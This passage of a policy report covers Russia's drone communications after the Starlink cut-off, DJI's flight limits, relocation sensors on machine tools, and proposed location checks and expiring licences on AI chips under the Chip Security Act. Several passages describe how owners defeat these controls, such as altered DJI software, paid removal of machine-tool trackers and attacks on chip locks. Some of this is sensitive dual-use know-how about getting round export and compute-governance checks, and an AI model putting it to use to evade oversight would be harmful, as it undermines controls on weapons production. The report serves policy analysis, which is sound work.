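| Rassvet satellites | A few hours of use by the end of July | Coverage for only part of the day |

Yamal and Express satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, so a drone's video would take about a quarter of a second to reach the pilot, and the pilot's command would take as long to return. At 150 kilometres an hour, the drone would travel 20 metres in that half second. It would travel about two metres during Starlink's delay of up to 50 milliseconds. The older satellites are adequate for messages between headquarters, but they need big dishes, which Ukrainian troops can use to find command posts.

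Mesh networks were the most useful replacement for Starlink on drones. Beskrestnov said that chains of Geran drones could pass signals over up to 600 kilometres. Russia had this technology before it lost Starlink, and Beskrestnov attributed the 1 February attack on a bus carrying miners, which killed 12 people, to drones with mesh modems. But keeping a chain of drones in the air costs much more than putting one Starlink terminal on a Molniya. *New Russian Tech Aimed At Ukraine* adds that relaying causes delays and that the constant transmissions make the drones easier to detect. Some Geran groups had received their orders through a single drone with a Starlink terminal, so the cut-off affected part of the mesh network as well. CEPA reports that relay stations in Belarus also help Russian drones stay connected over Ukraine.

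For shorter links, Russian units used Wi-Fi bridges, which are pairs of antennas that pass data between fixed points. An investigation cited by CEPA found that the American company Ubiquiti made about 80 per cent of the bridge equipment at Russian positions. This equipment, an ordinary product with no subscription to cancel, had partly replaced Starlink.

Rassvet ("Dawn") is Russia's attempt to build its own Starlink. The private company Bureau 1440 put the first 16 operational satellites into orbit in March 2026 and launched a second batch in July. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Skylink rival Rassvet is operational over Ukraine* (2026) reported at least two periods of coverage a day, of more than an hour each. Two or three periods of 60 to 90 minutes would give Russian forces a connection for 8 to 19 per cent of the day, which they could plan a strike around but could not run a front on. Euromaidan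 Press' *After SpaceX cuts off Starlink access, Russia launches first 16 satellites* estimates that stable service needs 200 to 250 satellites, while Starlink has more than 10,000.

Progress since then has been uneven. A second satellite had burned up in the atmosphere by early November, according to Meduza's *Russia’s answer to Starlink has lost another satellite* (2026). Murdoch's *Russia's Starlink rival falls short* (2026) relays Ukrainian intelligence findings that none of the 30 remaining satellites had reached its planned orbit and that the project relies on Chinese parts. Earlier reports put 12 satellites at their working altitude of 550 kilometres. Both can be right if the intended altitude was 800 kilometres, as Supercluster's *What We Know About Russia’s Answer to Starlink* reports. The satellites can work at the lower altitude, but each covers less ground.

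Russia is also short of ground terminals. In *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground*, Gutterman thinks Russia could wait years for a full service. Ukraine is also trying to delay the service by force. In August it struck the factory that makes the rockets for Rassvet launches, according to CEPA.

Even so, Russia is getting some military use from the system. On 3 December, Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations* reported that Ukrainian intelligence had found Rassvet equipment in a Molniya, the drone that had benefited so much from Starlink. A third batch of satellites was in orbit by the next day (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit*).

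In February a Ukrainian drone commander guessed that Russia would need about six months to find an alternative. About a month after the cut-off, Stupak expected it to take three months or longer. Basic communications recovered faster than that, but ten months after the cut-off Russia still had no cheap, continuous broadband link for small drones.

### A private company's decision

SpaceX could cut off the terminals because it kept control of the service after they were sold, but it had to be willing to use that control. Published accounts describe a request from Ukraine, not an order from the US government. Russian troops had been using the terminals for more than two years before the cut-off. Ukraine's fear of losing its own connections explains part of the delay, but Musk also kept denying that any terminals had been sold to Russia, directly or indirectly. In 2024 the Pentagon announced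 that it and SpaceX had successfully countered Russian use, but according to DroneXL, Russian terminals were back six months later.

Such decisions have also gone against Ukraine. The Insider, citing Reuters' sources, reports that Musk ordered a shutdown during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region in autumn 2022 because he feared a Russian nuclear response. Ukrainian sea drones also lost their connection on the way to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea. Several accounts say Musk switched the service off, but he has said it was never active there and that he refused to activate it. In either case, a company owner decided whether a military operation could go ahead.

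The US government can also exploit this dependence. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* reports that in February 2025 the United States threatened to cut off Ukraine's Starlink access unless it signed a minerals deal. Ukraine has no good alternative. The nearest, Eutelsat's OneWeb, has about 600 satellites and bulkier, more expensive terminals. *Ukraine Responds to Russia’s Starlink Use* (Lapaiev, 2026) treats this reliance on a single private provider as a problem Ukraine needs foreign help to solve. The whitelist increased this reliance, because the Ukrainian army now depends on SpaceX to keep the list correct as well as to provide the connection.

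### Did the cut-off push Russia towards autonomy?

An army that loses its radio links has more reason to let its drones find their own targets. Ukrainska Pravda concluded in February that the whitelist would mainly buy time before Russia extended the range and autonomy of its drones. The Molniya drone offers some support for that prediction. Russian units were flying it by Starlink in January, and by July some Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia had no antenna and apparently chose their own targets.

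No public evidence shows that the cut-off led Russia to move money or engineers from satellite links to onboard AI, although the timing fits. Russian developers were already adding AI parts to Geran drones in June 2025, and the V2U had flown without a modem before SpaceX acted. Jamming also gave them a reason to build drones that can fly without a link. The Rassvet equipment in the Molniya suggests that Russia wants both satellite links and onboard AI. A link lets a pilot choose among targets and call off an attack, and video from the flight can help train the software for drones that fly without one.

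## Locks already in use: flight limits in DJI drones and relocation sensors in machine tools

A drone or a lathe, unlike a Starlink terminal, needs no continuing service from its supplier, so a manufacturer that wants control after the sale has to build a hardware lock into the product. Two such locks have more than a decade of use behind them. One kept DJI's camera drones out of certain areas, and the other disables many Japanese machine tools when somebody moves them.

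### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI introduced its flight limits in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for consumer drones. According to Fortune (2015), the drone found its position by satellite navigation and compared it with a map of restricted areas, such as airports. The app warned the pilot near a restricted area, and the drone would not enter it. DJI was also adding temporary restrictions, for example over stadiums during matches.

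The system was voluntary, and DJI decided who could have an exemption. A pilot with official permission to fly near an airport still had to apply to DJI, wait for an employee to review the request and then get an unlocking licence. Even emergency services had to ask, and *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, from the Colorado Center of Excellence for Advanced Technology Aerial Firefighting, includes a model letter asking DJI to lift the limits on all of an agency's drones throughout the state.

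These limits worked better against careless pilots than determined ones, because the check ran inside a device the pilot owned. Soldiers in Ukraine have reportedly flown DJI drones with altered software that removed the limits. Such software is easy to copy, so unlocking more drones takes far less work than unlocking the first.

### The identification signal

DJI drones also broadcast an identification signal, which can include the positions of the drone and its pilot. In April 2022 DJI told The Verge, a technology news site, that the signal was encrypted. The security researcher Kevin Finisterre showed that it wasn't, and *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022) confirmed this for both radio protocols DJI used. The company kept the workings of one protocol secret, but a receiver could read its signal without a key.

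An open signal helps with oversight in peacetime because the police or an airport can identify a drone without DJI's help. In a war, the enemy can also read the signal and may use it to find the pilot. Soldiers therefore have a strong reason to remove it, so the drones used in war, which a government would most like to identify, are the least likely to keep broadcasting.

### DJI's withdrawal of the limits

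In January 2024 DJI began replacing its no-fly zones with warnings in Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the United States and the rest of the EU in January 2025, according to DJI (2025). The app now alerts pilots near restricted airspace but lets them decide whether to enter it.

DJI gave several reasons in a second statement. Aviation authorities hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade they had not made geofencing compulsory. They preferred Remote ID, a broadcast that works like a number plate. DJI's map also differed in places from the official US map, and its manual reviews delayed businesses and rescue services.

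AOPA's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* reports that some people suspected the change was retaliation for US restrictions on the company. DJI denied this, and its denial is supported by the same change it had made in Europe a year earlier.

DJI also says the system was always meant to educate pilots, not to enforce rules, but that is hard to reconcile with the system keeping drones out of some areas. Remote ID is only a partial replacement, because it can help the police find a drone but does not stop one. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and contextualizing the DJI drones GEO system updates* adds that some Remote ID technologies have technical limits and that many owners of older drones probably won't comply.

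Whatever its motives, DJI could remove the flight limits with a software update and didn't need any government's consent. Customers had complained about the limits, which gave DJI no legal advantage over competitors whose drones lacked them.

### Machine tools as a chokepoint

A computer-controlled machine tool cuts metal automatically, and the best models are accurate to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Arms factories use these machines to make engine parts, warhead housings and guidance system components, which a missile needs whichever computer guides it. *War Machine* (2024), a study by the Washington research group C4ADS, treats machine tools as one of the clearest examples of the Russian arms industry's dependence on foreign technology.

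Countries need machine tools and cannot quickly replace them with substitutes. ROTOBO, a Japanese association for trade with Russia and its neighbours, writes in *対ロシア経済制裁に対応した工作機械産業、レアアース産業の動き* (2026) that no country can make complex machinery, including weapons, without them, and that mastering the technology takes decades. Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia imported virtually all its computer-controlled machine tools, according to StateWatch, a Ukrainian research organisation. A handful of companies make the electronic controllers for these machines.

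Supply has become less concentrated because China has replaced the West as Russia's main supplier. StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025) argues that Chinese lathes are not good enough for the most precise work, but Chinese machines are evidently good enough for some weapons. Euromaidan Press' *Japanese and Chinese machine tools found on Russian bomb production lines* reports that investigators identified machines from Japan's Okuma and China's Hision on a line making guidance modules for bombs. The chokepoint is therefore strongest for the most precise machines.

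Military sales are hard to separate from civilian ones because the same lathe can make parts for cars or missiles. Morozova, Możański and Popovych (2026) report in *Arming the Enemy* that Poland alone has approved nearly 4,000 exports of dual-use machine tools since 2022, almost 600 of them to Türkiye. Officials can question each buyer, but they can't easily tell where a machine will be five years later or what it will be making.

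### How a relocation sensor works

The Japanese manufacturer Yamazaki Mazak began fitting relocation sensors to all its new machines around the start of 2007. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* explains that moving a machine trips the sensor, and the machine then won't restart until the owner enters a code from Mazak. Each move requires a new code. Mazak expected some customers to be reluctant to buy machines with the sensor.

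DMG Mori, a German-Japanese manufacturer, also sends an employee to the site. Its export-control staff first register the destination's coordinates and the employee's name. The employee then takes a second reading beside the machine and switches it on only if the coordinates match, according to DMG MORI's *Export Control*. A buyer therefore can't unlock the machine just by giving a false address over the telephone.

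Excessive vibration will also cause the sensor to stop a machine, even if nobody has moved it, according to a warning plate shown in *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a guide from the Japanese makers' association, JMTBA. The association asks owners to consult the supplier before they sell or scrap a machine, give it up in a bankruptcy, or move it to escape a disaster.

### Japan's incentives and requirements

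Japan has encouraged these sensors mainly by making exports easier for companies that use them. A foreign buyer of a sensitive machine normally promises to get the exporter's consent before moving it. From October 2010 the economy ministry, METI, waived that promise for moves within the same country if the machine had a sensor and its owner and user stayed the same.

METI's October 2010 notice set conditions for the waiver. The manufacturer had to guarantee that the sensor would detect a move to another factory, another building on the same site or another floor. The manufacturer also had to keep the password secret and get the exporter's agreement before giving it out. The exporter had to check that the buyer was using the machine as it had pledged in writing.

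In March 2014 METI made the sensor compulsory for some stock sales, in which an exporter ships a sensitive machine to a foreign dealer before there is a final customer. This allowed such sales to China and India for the first time, but it also required the sensor in countries where dealers had not needed it before. In 2015 CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, asked the ministry to exempt seven of these countries, including Thailand, Vietnam and Taiwan.

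CISTEC's members said the sensor would make small lathes too expensive to compete. Companies without a local service network would have to send staff from Japan to enter the password. CISTEC also thought it unfair to burden honest dealers because others kept breaking their promises, and wanted METI to penalise the offenders instead.

Machine tools accounted for most of the broken pledges that exporters reported. In October 2021, CISTEC and the makers' association jointly asked METI not to count cases in which the relocation sensor had already disabled the machine, arguing that a machine that can't cut metal can't make weapons. The request suggests that sensors had stopped some machines after unauthorised moves, though it gives no number.

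METI has since added another incentive. According to its May 2025 summary of rule changes, it extended a type of bulk licence, which covers many shipments at once, to machines with relocation sensors going to certain countries. Japanese manufacturers therefore get something in return for the cost of the lock, while DJI never got anything for its own.

### Machines in Russian arms plants

Ukrainian military intelligence has identified about 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) estimates that 80 per cent arrived before the full-scale invasion, which leaves about 280 that came later. Morozova and colleagues write that more than 1,400 machines have arrived since February 2022. They also cite Ukrainian services, so they probably mistook the total for the number of recent arrivals. Either way, the number of imports must be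 higher, because a single Russian dealer, AMG, supplies hundreds of machines a year.

DMG Mori made 148 of the machines that Ukrainian intelligence identified. At least 36 are at UEC Saturn, which makes engines for cruise missiles and military aircraft, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Machine tools for war* (2026). DMG Mori says that all its new machines have had a relocation sensor since 1 January 2024, and that it cannot trace or control older machines without one.

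Customs records show that DMG Mori machines kept arriving in Russia during the war. Equipment worth at least $1.2 million from the company's Polish factory had reached the country by the end of November 2024. The last delivery the journalists traced was a lathe built in 2017 and worth almost $82,000. The buyer was a Russian company that has two employees and advertises wooden corks on its website.

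In another case, DMG Mori (2024) says an internal investigation found that employees in Russia had sold 122 Russian-built machines without management's permission. The Russian state took control of the factory in February 2024. A relocation sensor offers little protection against employees who can authorise an installation themselves, or against a government that seizes machines without moving them.

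The largest documented flow involves Tsugami, a Japanese maker of precision lathes. Its shipments to Russia rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024, mostly through China, and only 4 of the 206 shipments in 2024 were marked as used, according to The Insider's *Yen don't stink*. Japanese officials found that more than 300 Tsugami machines had gone missing after being sold to seven Chinese companies, and about 30 had turned up in Russia by August 2025 (Prots, 2025, *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*).

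Prots adds that nobody can disable these machines remotely. They could still have had relocation sensors, which need no remote connection. If they did, the locks failed on a large scale. But they may not have had them, because Tsugami also builds machines in China, and a Japanese condition on exports from Japan doesn't automatically cover those. Tsugami also specialises in lathes for small, complex parts, and CISTEC's members said a sensor would be too expensive for small lathes.

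### Keys, connections and physical possession

| Question | DJI's flight limits | Relocation sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key? | DJI | The manufacturer, sometimes with the exporter's consent |
| Does the lock work offline? | Yes, but new zones need an update | Yes, and restarting needs the manufacturer |
| What can an owner with time do? | Install altered software | Try to defeat the lock on each machine |
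| What did honest users lose? | Flights and time spent waiting for approval | Working time, easy resale and money |

Both locks can work without an internet connection, so they suit a battlefield or a closed arms plant. But the manufacturer may never learn that somebody has broken the lock. SpaceX, by contrast, could change its speed limit and list of approved terminals whenever Russian troops found a way around them.

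An owner who physically possesses a machine can also keep trying to break its lock out of the manufacturer's sight, and needs to succeed only once. Militarnyi's *Blood on the Blueprints* reports that Russians have defeated both location trackers and access codes on imported machine tools, but does not report how often.

### Whether a lock holds better on a heavy machine

A relocation sensor is likely to outlast a drone's flight limits. A machine tool weighs tonnes and stays in one place, so a manufacturer can send someone to inspect it. It also needs spare parts and skilled maintenance for many years. DMG Mori says it checks customers when it provides parts or service, and Japan has ordered Tsugami to stop supporting its machines in Russia. A drone may be lost within weeks, and a soldier who crashes one usually replaces it without contacting DJI.

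However, a factory can afford to spend much more on unlocking a machine tool than a soldier would on a drone, because it can then use the machine for decades. In 2024 a Russian company told a journalist posing as a customer that it would disable a machine's tracker for roughly $5,600 to $11,200. That would add 7 to 14 per cent to the price of the $82,000 lathe. The offer does not prove that the company could do it, but a fee of that size would deter few arms factories.

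A Russian dealer in machine tools told the same journalist that it would turn down an order if the manufacturer could see the machine going to Russia and refuse to activate it. The dealer also said that its richest clients had found technicians who could disable trackers. This suggests that the lock puts off some buyers and raises costs for others.

The trade in used machines is weaker evidence that the locks work. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* reports that Russian buyers have bought decades-old Western machines from Chinese factories, and a Turkish broker told undercover reporters that new machines had become harder to supply than used ones. The broker mainly blamed the requirement to name the final user, though effective locks on new machines would have the same effect. He also told Ukrainska Pravda's reporter that he could still get new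 DMG Mori machines, with difficulty.

Even a perfect lock on new machines would take many years to affect Russian production. If factories replaced one machine in twenty each year, and every new one from January 2024 had a sensor, only about 15 per cent of their machines would have one by the end of 2026. Second-hand dealers could still resell the other 85 per cent. Armies replace drones much faster, so a new lock would be on most of an army's drones within months, if users could not disable it.

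The evidence therefore only partly supports the heavy machine's advantage. DJI's limits failed against determined users, and the company then chose to remove them, while Japanese manufacturers have kept their sensors for almost 20 years and extended them to more machines. But most of the machines found in Russian plants either were built before the sensors became universal or have no public record of whether they had one. A fair test would compare how many DMG Mori machines built just before and just after January 2024 end up working in Russia. The customs records behind the Polish investigation stop in March 2025, which is too early to show much about machines that usually reach Russia second-hand.

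## Proposed location checks and licences inside AI chips

The relocation sensor in a machine tool detects that somebody has moved the machine, but not where it has gone. Engineers have proposed mechanisms for AI chips that would go further. Some would show roughly where a chip is, others would record what its owner does with it, and the strictest would stop it unless an authority kept renewing its licence. Most of the proposals concern data-centre chips, which stay in one place and usually have a permanent network connection, whereas a chip in a drone moves and may have no connection at all.

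### Timing a signed reply

A delay-based location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that should never leave it. The manufacturer or a government also runs trusted servers at known places, which engineers call landmarks. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number that nobody could have guessed in advance.
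2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, to make sure that the reply came from that particular chip, and measures how long it took.
4. The server works out the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the chip's reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Light in an optical fibre is about a third slower, which would lower the limit to about 1,000 kilometres, but 1,500 is the more cautious figure because part of the route might be by radio. The chip is probably much closer than either limit, since cables take detours and signing the reply takes time.

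A reply within 10 milliseconds to a server in Singapore would prove that the chip is not in mainland China or on Hainan Island, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A server in Hanoi would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out China, because the border is only about 140 kilometres from the city.

A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as its key is still secret. A slow reply may mean that the chip was smuggled or just that the network is congested, so someone has to investigate.

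Location checks would be cheap. Brass and Aarne estimate that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years (cited in Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

### Licences that run out

An expiring licence lets an authority stop a chip, which a location check can't do because it only provides information. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, which Ansari describes, each chip has a usage allowance that falls as the chip runs. Before the allowance runs out, a circuit on the chip generates a random number, and the authority signs a licence for that number. The circuit checks the signature against a public key wired into the silicon and tops up the allowance. The owner can't reuse an old licence, because each licence needs a new number. Without a valid licence, the chip starts making errors and becomes useless.

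Petrie proposes putting thousands of these circuits on one chip, each controlling a different part, so that defeating one would not unlock the rest. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up 400 million of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, or 0.5 per cent.

RAND, an American research organisation, describes a gentler scheme that would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. An H200 would then have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 158, less than half that of a Jetson Orin NX. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells customers extra features in processors they already own.

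A licence does not need a live connection. An operator could carry the random number out of an isolated building and bring the signed licence back on a memory stick.

### Signed reports and FlexHEG

The H100 already has some of the features needed to produce signed reports of its use. It counts its own operations and memory traffic, and it can use a built-in key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Nvidia built the signing function for cloud computing, where customers share machines they do not own. A regulator might want similar reports on the total computation in a training run. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for reports when the chip's owner wants to cheat.

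Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a second processor to do the checking. This guarantee processor would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, and all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through it. It could count operations, keep digital fingerprints of the training data and block work that broke agreed rules. If somebody opened the enclosure, the guarantee processor would erase its keys or blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

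Rival countries would all have to trust this processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two blocs could each supply one, and that the device should lock if their outputs differ. They would also have inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If p is the share that inspectors test and n is the number of compromised devices, the chance of testing at least one compromised device is:

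1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Sampling has a 63 per cent chance of detecting tampering if 1,000 devices are compromised, but less than a 10 per cent chance if 100 are. It is therefore a reasonable defence against somebody equipping a secret data centre, but a weak one against somebody trying to steal a powerful model, who may need only one compromised device.

### What exists and what needs new silicon

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four classes by readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have prototypes or products that work today, and "near-term" ones need more engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" look plausible but have no working prototype, and speculative ones are only concepts.

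| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location check in software | Near-term | Landmark servers and software, since the H100 has suitable secure hardware |
| Location check in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D | New silicon |
| Register of individual chips | Near-term | Reliable identifiers and cooperation from owners |
| Signed reports from existing secure hardware | Near-term | Protection against a hostile state that holds the chip |
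| Tamper-resistant counting of operations | Requires R&D | New silicon |
| Expiring licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D | New silicon |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | A guarantee processor and a secure enclosure |
| Training runs that need several governments' signatures | Speculative | A prototype and agreement on who signs |

Ansari rates the technology for remote disablement as requiring R&D, but rates its political prospects as speculative because most states would have to accept control by the few that make advanced chips.

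Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If chip companies had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the mechanisms would become common between late 2031 and 2034.

Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not on tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Location checks may be further along than the table suggests. Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. However, demonstrating a check with a cooperative owner is much easier than checking a chip whose owner wants to hide it.

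### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers want location checks because smuggling routes pass through many countries and companies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as lacking the resources to police these routes. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track AI chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up.

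The bill that followed in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, has since become milder. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) contains the version that the bill's sponsors sought to add to the annual defence bill in June. This version would require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. The options include a timed signal to a landmark server, a regular inspection, or a trusted American company's statement that it still has all its chips. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, would choose among them.

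The June text neither directs the department to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to hardware nor forbids them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that would have protected buyers more strongly by prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process.

The department would have a year to impose the first requirements. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the original bill allowed only 180 days. If the Act becomes law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise visits, so a company could prepare for them. A register of chips and their users would help enforcement, but the Act would not require the department to keep one.

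The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, costing $12 million up to 2031. The House committee vote on the bill was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version included the Act and that Congress was likely to pass it within days.

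The June text would not require location checks in drones. Its only provision on weapons requires an annual report on how China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, uses AI. The Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined the covered chips by their entries on the control list, so a future Jetson fast enough to be listed might have needed a security mechanism. The 2026 version applies only to data-centre chips.

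### Nvidia's software and the dispute over back doors

Nvidia announced its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The investor site Parameter describes the software as a voluntary program that customers install themselves. It estimates each machine's position from network data and shows it on a map, but outsiders cannot use it to intervene. The software could help a company that has lost track of its own equipment, but a smuggler would not install it. An internet address is also much weaker evidence of location than a signed, timed reply.

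The American chip industry's main association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says the trade associations want proof that the checks work on a global scale before anyone is required to deploy them, and that this proof would be impossible to obtain without the requirement. The criticism is fair, but a limited trial would avoid the problem. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly already uses a similar method to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers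 in smuggling crackdown*. Because Alphabet has no reason to cheat its own checks, its experience is better evidence of their cost than of their security.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had neither back doors nor kill switches. A year later Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and two related bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

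The fear of back doors is reasonable even if Nvidia's denial is true. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think a hidden flaw in a chip's physical defences would be even harder to find than one in its cryptography. Publishing the design would help, but a suspicious government might still insist on jointly developing a new design.

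China's objection has more force against expiring licences than against location checks. A location check shows a foreign authority which country a chip is in, while an expiring licence would let that authority shut down a data centre during a crisis. However, the buyer can't easily confirm that a chip with location checks lacks a licence mechanism.

### On a chip inside a drone or vehicle

HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* contrasts Foster's claim that tracking technology exists with Nvidia's statement that it can't track products after sale. But Nvidia was talking about second-hand Jetsons. The 2026 text does not cover them, and the tracking technology would work much less well on them.

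A V2U drone without a modem could not respond to a landmark server. A rule that shut down every chip that failed to respond would stop the drone, but it would also stop crop sprayers in remote fields and inspection robots in tunnels. Allowing chips to go for long periods without responding would keep those machines running, but an attack drone could complete its only mission in that time.

Even if a drone had a connection, signal timing would locate it only roughly. A 50-millisecond round trip over Starlink puts the chip within 7,500 kilometres of the server. Over the older, higher satellites that Russia uses, a half-second round trip gives a limit of 75,000 kilometres, almost twice the distance round the Earth. These limits are too broad to distinguish between opposing troops in Ukraine, who may be only a few kilometres apart. Satellite navigation is far more precise, but armies jam it,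 and the chip would have to rely on a receiver that the chip's owner controls.

A vehicle or drone may also cross a border lawfully, as when a lorry makes a delivery, so its presence in another country is less suspicious than that of a data-centre chip.

The low price of embedded computers limits how much protection a manufacturer can add. Aarne and Petrie use a 5 per cent overhead as an example for FlexHEG. That would be about $11,000 for each server in the failed $170 million smuggling order, but only $12 for a $249 Jetson kit, which would have to cover both the guarantee processor and the enclosure. Software checks cost much less per device, but somebody still has to deal with the failures.

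Suppose a million modules are in use, each is checked monthly, and one check in a thousand fails by mistake. The manufacturer would then have 1,000 false alarms a month. If BIS investigated them with the ten extra employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, each employee would have about 100 new cases a month, most involving students and small firms.

An enemy can capture locked chips on the battlefield and try to break into them. Ansari expects that a state with a good laboratory could break into individual chips but not thousands of them. This limits the harm if every chip takes days of physical work. A software flaw is more dangerous because the same attack may work on every copy, as it did with DJI's flight limits. Ansari also warns that security features proven in data centres may fail in embedded devices, and cites research that found flaws in the protected areas of small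 processors. An army would be reluctant to fly drones with an off-switch that the enemy might learn to use.

Many drones don't last long enough to need a second licence. If a licence runs for 30 days from first use and the drone crashes after a week, the expiry date has no effect. Expiry might matter more for missiles, which can spend months in storage, although a factory could fit and activate the computer shortly before launch.

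Cars are much better candidates. Many have a mobile connection, and over their years of use they need software updates that the manufacturer can withhold. Power grid equipment stays in one place, and its operators often keep it off the internet for security, so a lock like the one in a machine tool might suit it better than an online check.

### Activation and serial numbers

Some simpler variants would not need a connection during use. The table separates published proposals from inferences about how they might apply to embedded chips.

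| Variant | Status |
|---|---|
| Register of data-centre chips by serial number | Published, and optional in the June text of the Chip Security Act |
| The same register for Jetsons and similar modules | Inference |
| One-time activation before a module will run | Inference, with a precedent in DMG Mori's machine tools |
| Software updates only for registered modules | Inference |
| FlexHEG checks on military machines under an international agreement | Published as a possible application by Aarne and Petrie |

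With one-time activation, a module would leave the factory locked. The buyer would connect it to the manufacturer's server, which would look up the serial number, time the module's reply and unlock it permanently. A drone containing the module could then fly without a connection, and nobody could switch it off by attacking the server.

This would create useful records, but it would not stop a trader from activating modules in a permitted country and then sending them to Russia. If a distributor in Germany sold 1,400 modules for a robotics course and all of them first started up in the United Arab Emirates, the manufacturer would have good reason to question the sale. If Ukrainian examiners found a readable serial number on a module in a missile, the manufacturer could look up when and where it was activated without needing every reseller's help.

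Requiring online activation would inconvenience laboratories that work offline, and customers would worry about what would happen if the manufacturer shut down its server. Some customers might switch to a Chinese computer without the lock. Registration without activation would annoy fewer people but would depend on resellers reporting honestly. Either requirement could apply to bulk orders first.

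### Whether to start with data centres

There is a good case for trying location checks on data-centre chips first. A few companies own large numbers of these chips in fixed buildings with fast connections, and a check often only needs to show which country a chip is in. The H100 already has much of the necessary hardware. If a rack worth millions of dollars fails several checks, sending an inspector is easy to justify. Ansari adds that governments can impose such mechanisms only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and China is working to end that concentration.

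Starting there also lets engineers learn how often checks fail by mistake before anyone tries them on a million cheap modules. It is sensible to test location checks before licences because they are less intrusive. A flawed location check would waste an inspector's time, whereas a flawed licence could stop a hospital's computers.

The most serious objection is that the checks would have almost no effect on the weapons described so far, because none of them carries a data-centre chip. Even if the Chip Security Act ended all smuggling of H200s, Russia could keep building its Molniya drones. The checks could still slow military work that needs large models, but a government should not count them as a control on drones.

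The controls could also weaken themselves over time. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls encourage the rival to develop its own technology, while very lenient ones allow steady evasion. Location checks are probably mild enough to avoid most of the push toward rival technology. Remote off-switches would give China and other buyers a much stronger reason to pay for inferior chips that nobody abroad can disable.

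For small weapons, a trial of activation records on bulk orders of Jetson modules would be more informative than another lock on the H200. Jetson Orin modules can already check for signed software at startup, so the trial might not need new chips. Investigators would then have to trace modules found in wreckage to see whether they came from a few distributors or from hundreds of unrelated buyers.

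## Import bans on connected vehicles, drones and grid equipment

Buyers who distrust a supplier's government worry that the supplier can still control a machine after selling it. SpaceX disabled Russian terminals through a live connection, and many Chinese-made cars, buses, solar inverters and drones have such connections too. Some governments now refuse to buy these machines, while others buy them and try to control the connection.

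### The US connected-vehicle rule

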